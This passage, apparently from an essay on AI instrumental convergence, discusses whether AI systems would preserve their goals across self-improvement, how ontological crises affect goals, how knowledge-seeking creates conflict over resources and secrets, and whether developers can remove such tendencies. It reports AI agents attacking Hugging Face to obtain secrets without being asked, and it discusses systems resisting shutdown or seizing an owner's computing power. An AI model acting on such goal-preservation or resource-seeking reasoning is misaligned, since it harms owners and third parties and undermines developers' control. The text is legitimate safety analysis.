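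How much this deters the system depends on what it expects to achieve without the successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 60 percent of its goals alone, while a successor with the same goals would achieve 90 percent and one with different goals would achieve none of them. The system should then build the successor only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its goals will survive. If it expects to achieve only 9 percent alone, it breaks even with a 10 percent chance that they survive. A system that expects to achieve almost nothing alone, or that expects a rival to build something more capable, therefore has much less reason not to build a successor.

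Small, tested changes would reduce the risk of each upgrade, but the risks add up. If each of 20 upgrades has a 97 percent chance of preserving the system's goals, the chance that all 20 preserve them is about 54 percent.

Salib's argument applies to some kinds of improvement more than others. Looking up a solvent's boiling point or writing a faster program for multiplying matrices doesn't change the system's goals, but retraining its weights or designing a new kind of model might. The same worry also gives the system a reason to learn how to make a successor share its goals. If it learned how, it would no longer have this reason to avoid improving itself.

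Gallow's results partly agree with Salib, since a random agent tends to keep its desires but doesn't generally tend to enhance itself. But a system that cares only about its present task has no reason to either oppose or build a successor with other goals. The developer may also be the one who decides whether to build a successor, and might want the goals to change.

### When a discovery unsettles the goal itself

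Learning can leave a system's goal poorly defined even if nobody changes the system. As Peter de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and a discovery may lead the agent to replace that model with one that doesn't include them.

Suppose a paint factory's controller has the goal of matching a sample's colour, and its model treats colour as a single property. The controller then learns that two paints can match in daylight but look different under a lamp. "The same colour" could now mean a match in daylight or a match under the lamp, and the original goal doesn't specify which matters.

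De Blanc proposed comparing the two models to find which states of the new one behave most like states of the old one, so that the agent can carry its values across. If the controller decided there was a 70 percent probability that a paint which matches only in daylight corresponded to its old idea of a match, it would give that paint 70 percent of the value of a full match. This lets the controller continue, though two reasonable comparisons might give different figures.

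Such a crisis would deter an agent only if the agent foresaw it, and it usually wouldn't, because it can't easily assign a probability to a discovery it has no concept for. Ignorance also wouldn't protect most goals. A controller that cares about what customers see on their walls gains nothing from ignorance, since the paint will fail to match under their lamps whether or not the controller knows why. A controller that cared only about the reading in its own model would have more reason to avoid the discovery.

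Most ordinary facts, such as the price of resin, don't raise this problem. The risk is greater when an agent learns deep theories of matter or minds, or when its goals rely on vague ideas such as human welfare. In those cases, de Blanc's problem mainly makes the agent's later behaviour hard to predict, and does less to stop it from learning.

### What the search takes from other people

Premise 3 is doubtful for much research, because one agent can learn a theorem without leaving less of it for anyone else. Tarsney makes a similar point about power, using the example of friends so deferential that any of them could decide everyone's pizza toppings just by asking. They all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. They would start to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped giving way.

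Reading published papers takes almost nothing from anyone, and proving theorems on a computer its owner has set aside for that takes little more. Larger searches, such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, compete with other uses of the same chips, although in that case OpenAI itself decided how to use its computers. The conflict becomes serious when a system takes computing power that the owner wanted for something else.

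Physical experiments can use land, energy and materials, and they can injure people or pollute a river. An agent takes these harms into account only if its goal gives weight to avoiding them or someone penalizes it for causing them. Suppose an experiment would gain the agent 10 units and use up 4, but do 50 units of damage to a nearby town. An agent that didn't care about the town and expected no punishment would run the experiment. A company in the same position would too, which is one reason we have environmental law.

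Seeking secrets causes conflict at any scale because their owners want to keep them, even though reading a password takes no more computing than reading a recipe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were looking for secrets, and they harmed someone even though they weren't trying to gather chips or money.

Knowledge can also reduce an agent's demand for resources. If a controller has a fixed amount of calculation to do, an algorithm that is twice as fast frees half its computing time. A machine that calculates digits of pi without limit, however, would use the freed time to calculate more. Better methods therefore ease the conflict over resources for agents with limited goals, but may not for agents with unlimited ones.

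Heylighen argues that thinking alone can't make a system all-knowing, because people, markets and weather are too unpredictable and good data about them are scarce. A system would also have to learn by interacting with the world, and he thinks people using AI and scientific instruments together would do this best. If he is right, a system can't gain overwhelming power by reasoning alone. But it would also have more reason to seek sensors, laboratories and access to other people's data, and these are the means most likely to cause conflict. Depending on people for these things might make it cooperate, at least until it no longer needed their help.

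The other half of premise 3 concerns what an agent can do with knowledge. A system might find a proof that breaks a bank's encryption without taking anything from the bank. The bank loses money only if the system, or someone else who learns of the proof, uses it against the bank. The danger then comes from goals that conflict with the bank's, which the search for knowledge makes easier to achieve. A system that wanted to protect the bank could use the same proof to warn it.

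### Whether developers could remove the tendency

Tarsney divides premise 4 into two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that making a system intelligent won't by itself give it good goals. The other is that developers find it hard to instil the goals they want, or at least to be confident before deployment that they have succeeded. He doesn't defend either claim, and he thinks it's unclear whether reliably removing unwanted tendencies will be hard.

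A system could also have a direct aversion to certain means, whatever they would achieve. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power might remain. But developers don't choose preferences at random. They can train a system to refuse to break into computers, though how much this helps depends on how reliably the training works in situations it didn't cover.

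Heylighen is optimistic about language models. They learn from human writing, which mostly condemns murder and theft, so he expects them to choose steps that are acceptable as well as effective. He also thinks their goals come from users' requests rather than from any drive of their own. His account may explain why models often behave decently, but it doesn't explain July's attack, which agents built on language models carried out without being asked to.

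Seeking knowledge also presents a problem that seeking money or survival doesn't, because developers need systems to look things up. They could try to train a system not to resist being switched off, and would lose little if they fully succeeded. With knowledge, they need the system to search widely by permitted means and to stop when only forbidden ones remain. That is harder to specify, because opening a manual and opening someone's private records may take the same command.

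Developers can sometimes remove a system's reason to seek information. A system that already has the information it needs gains nothing by stealing it. Sharadin similarly suggests that guaranteeing every agent a basic income would remove the choice between extreme resources and none. Giving a system a short task also leaves it less time in which it could benefit from research. But developers can provide only the information they already have, which excludes the answer to any unsolved scientific problem the system was built to solve.
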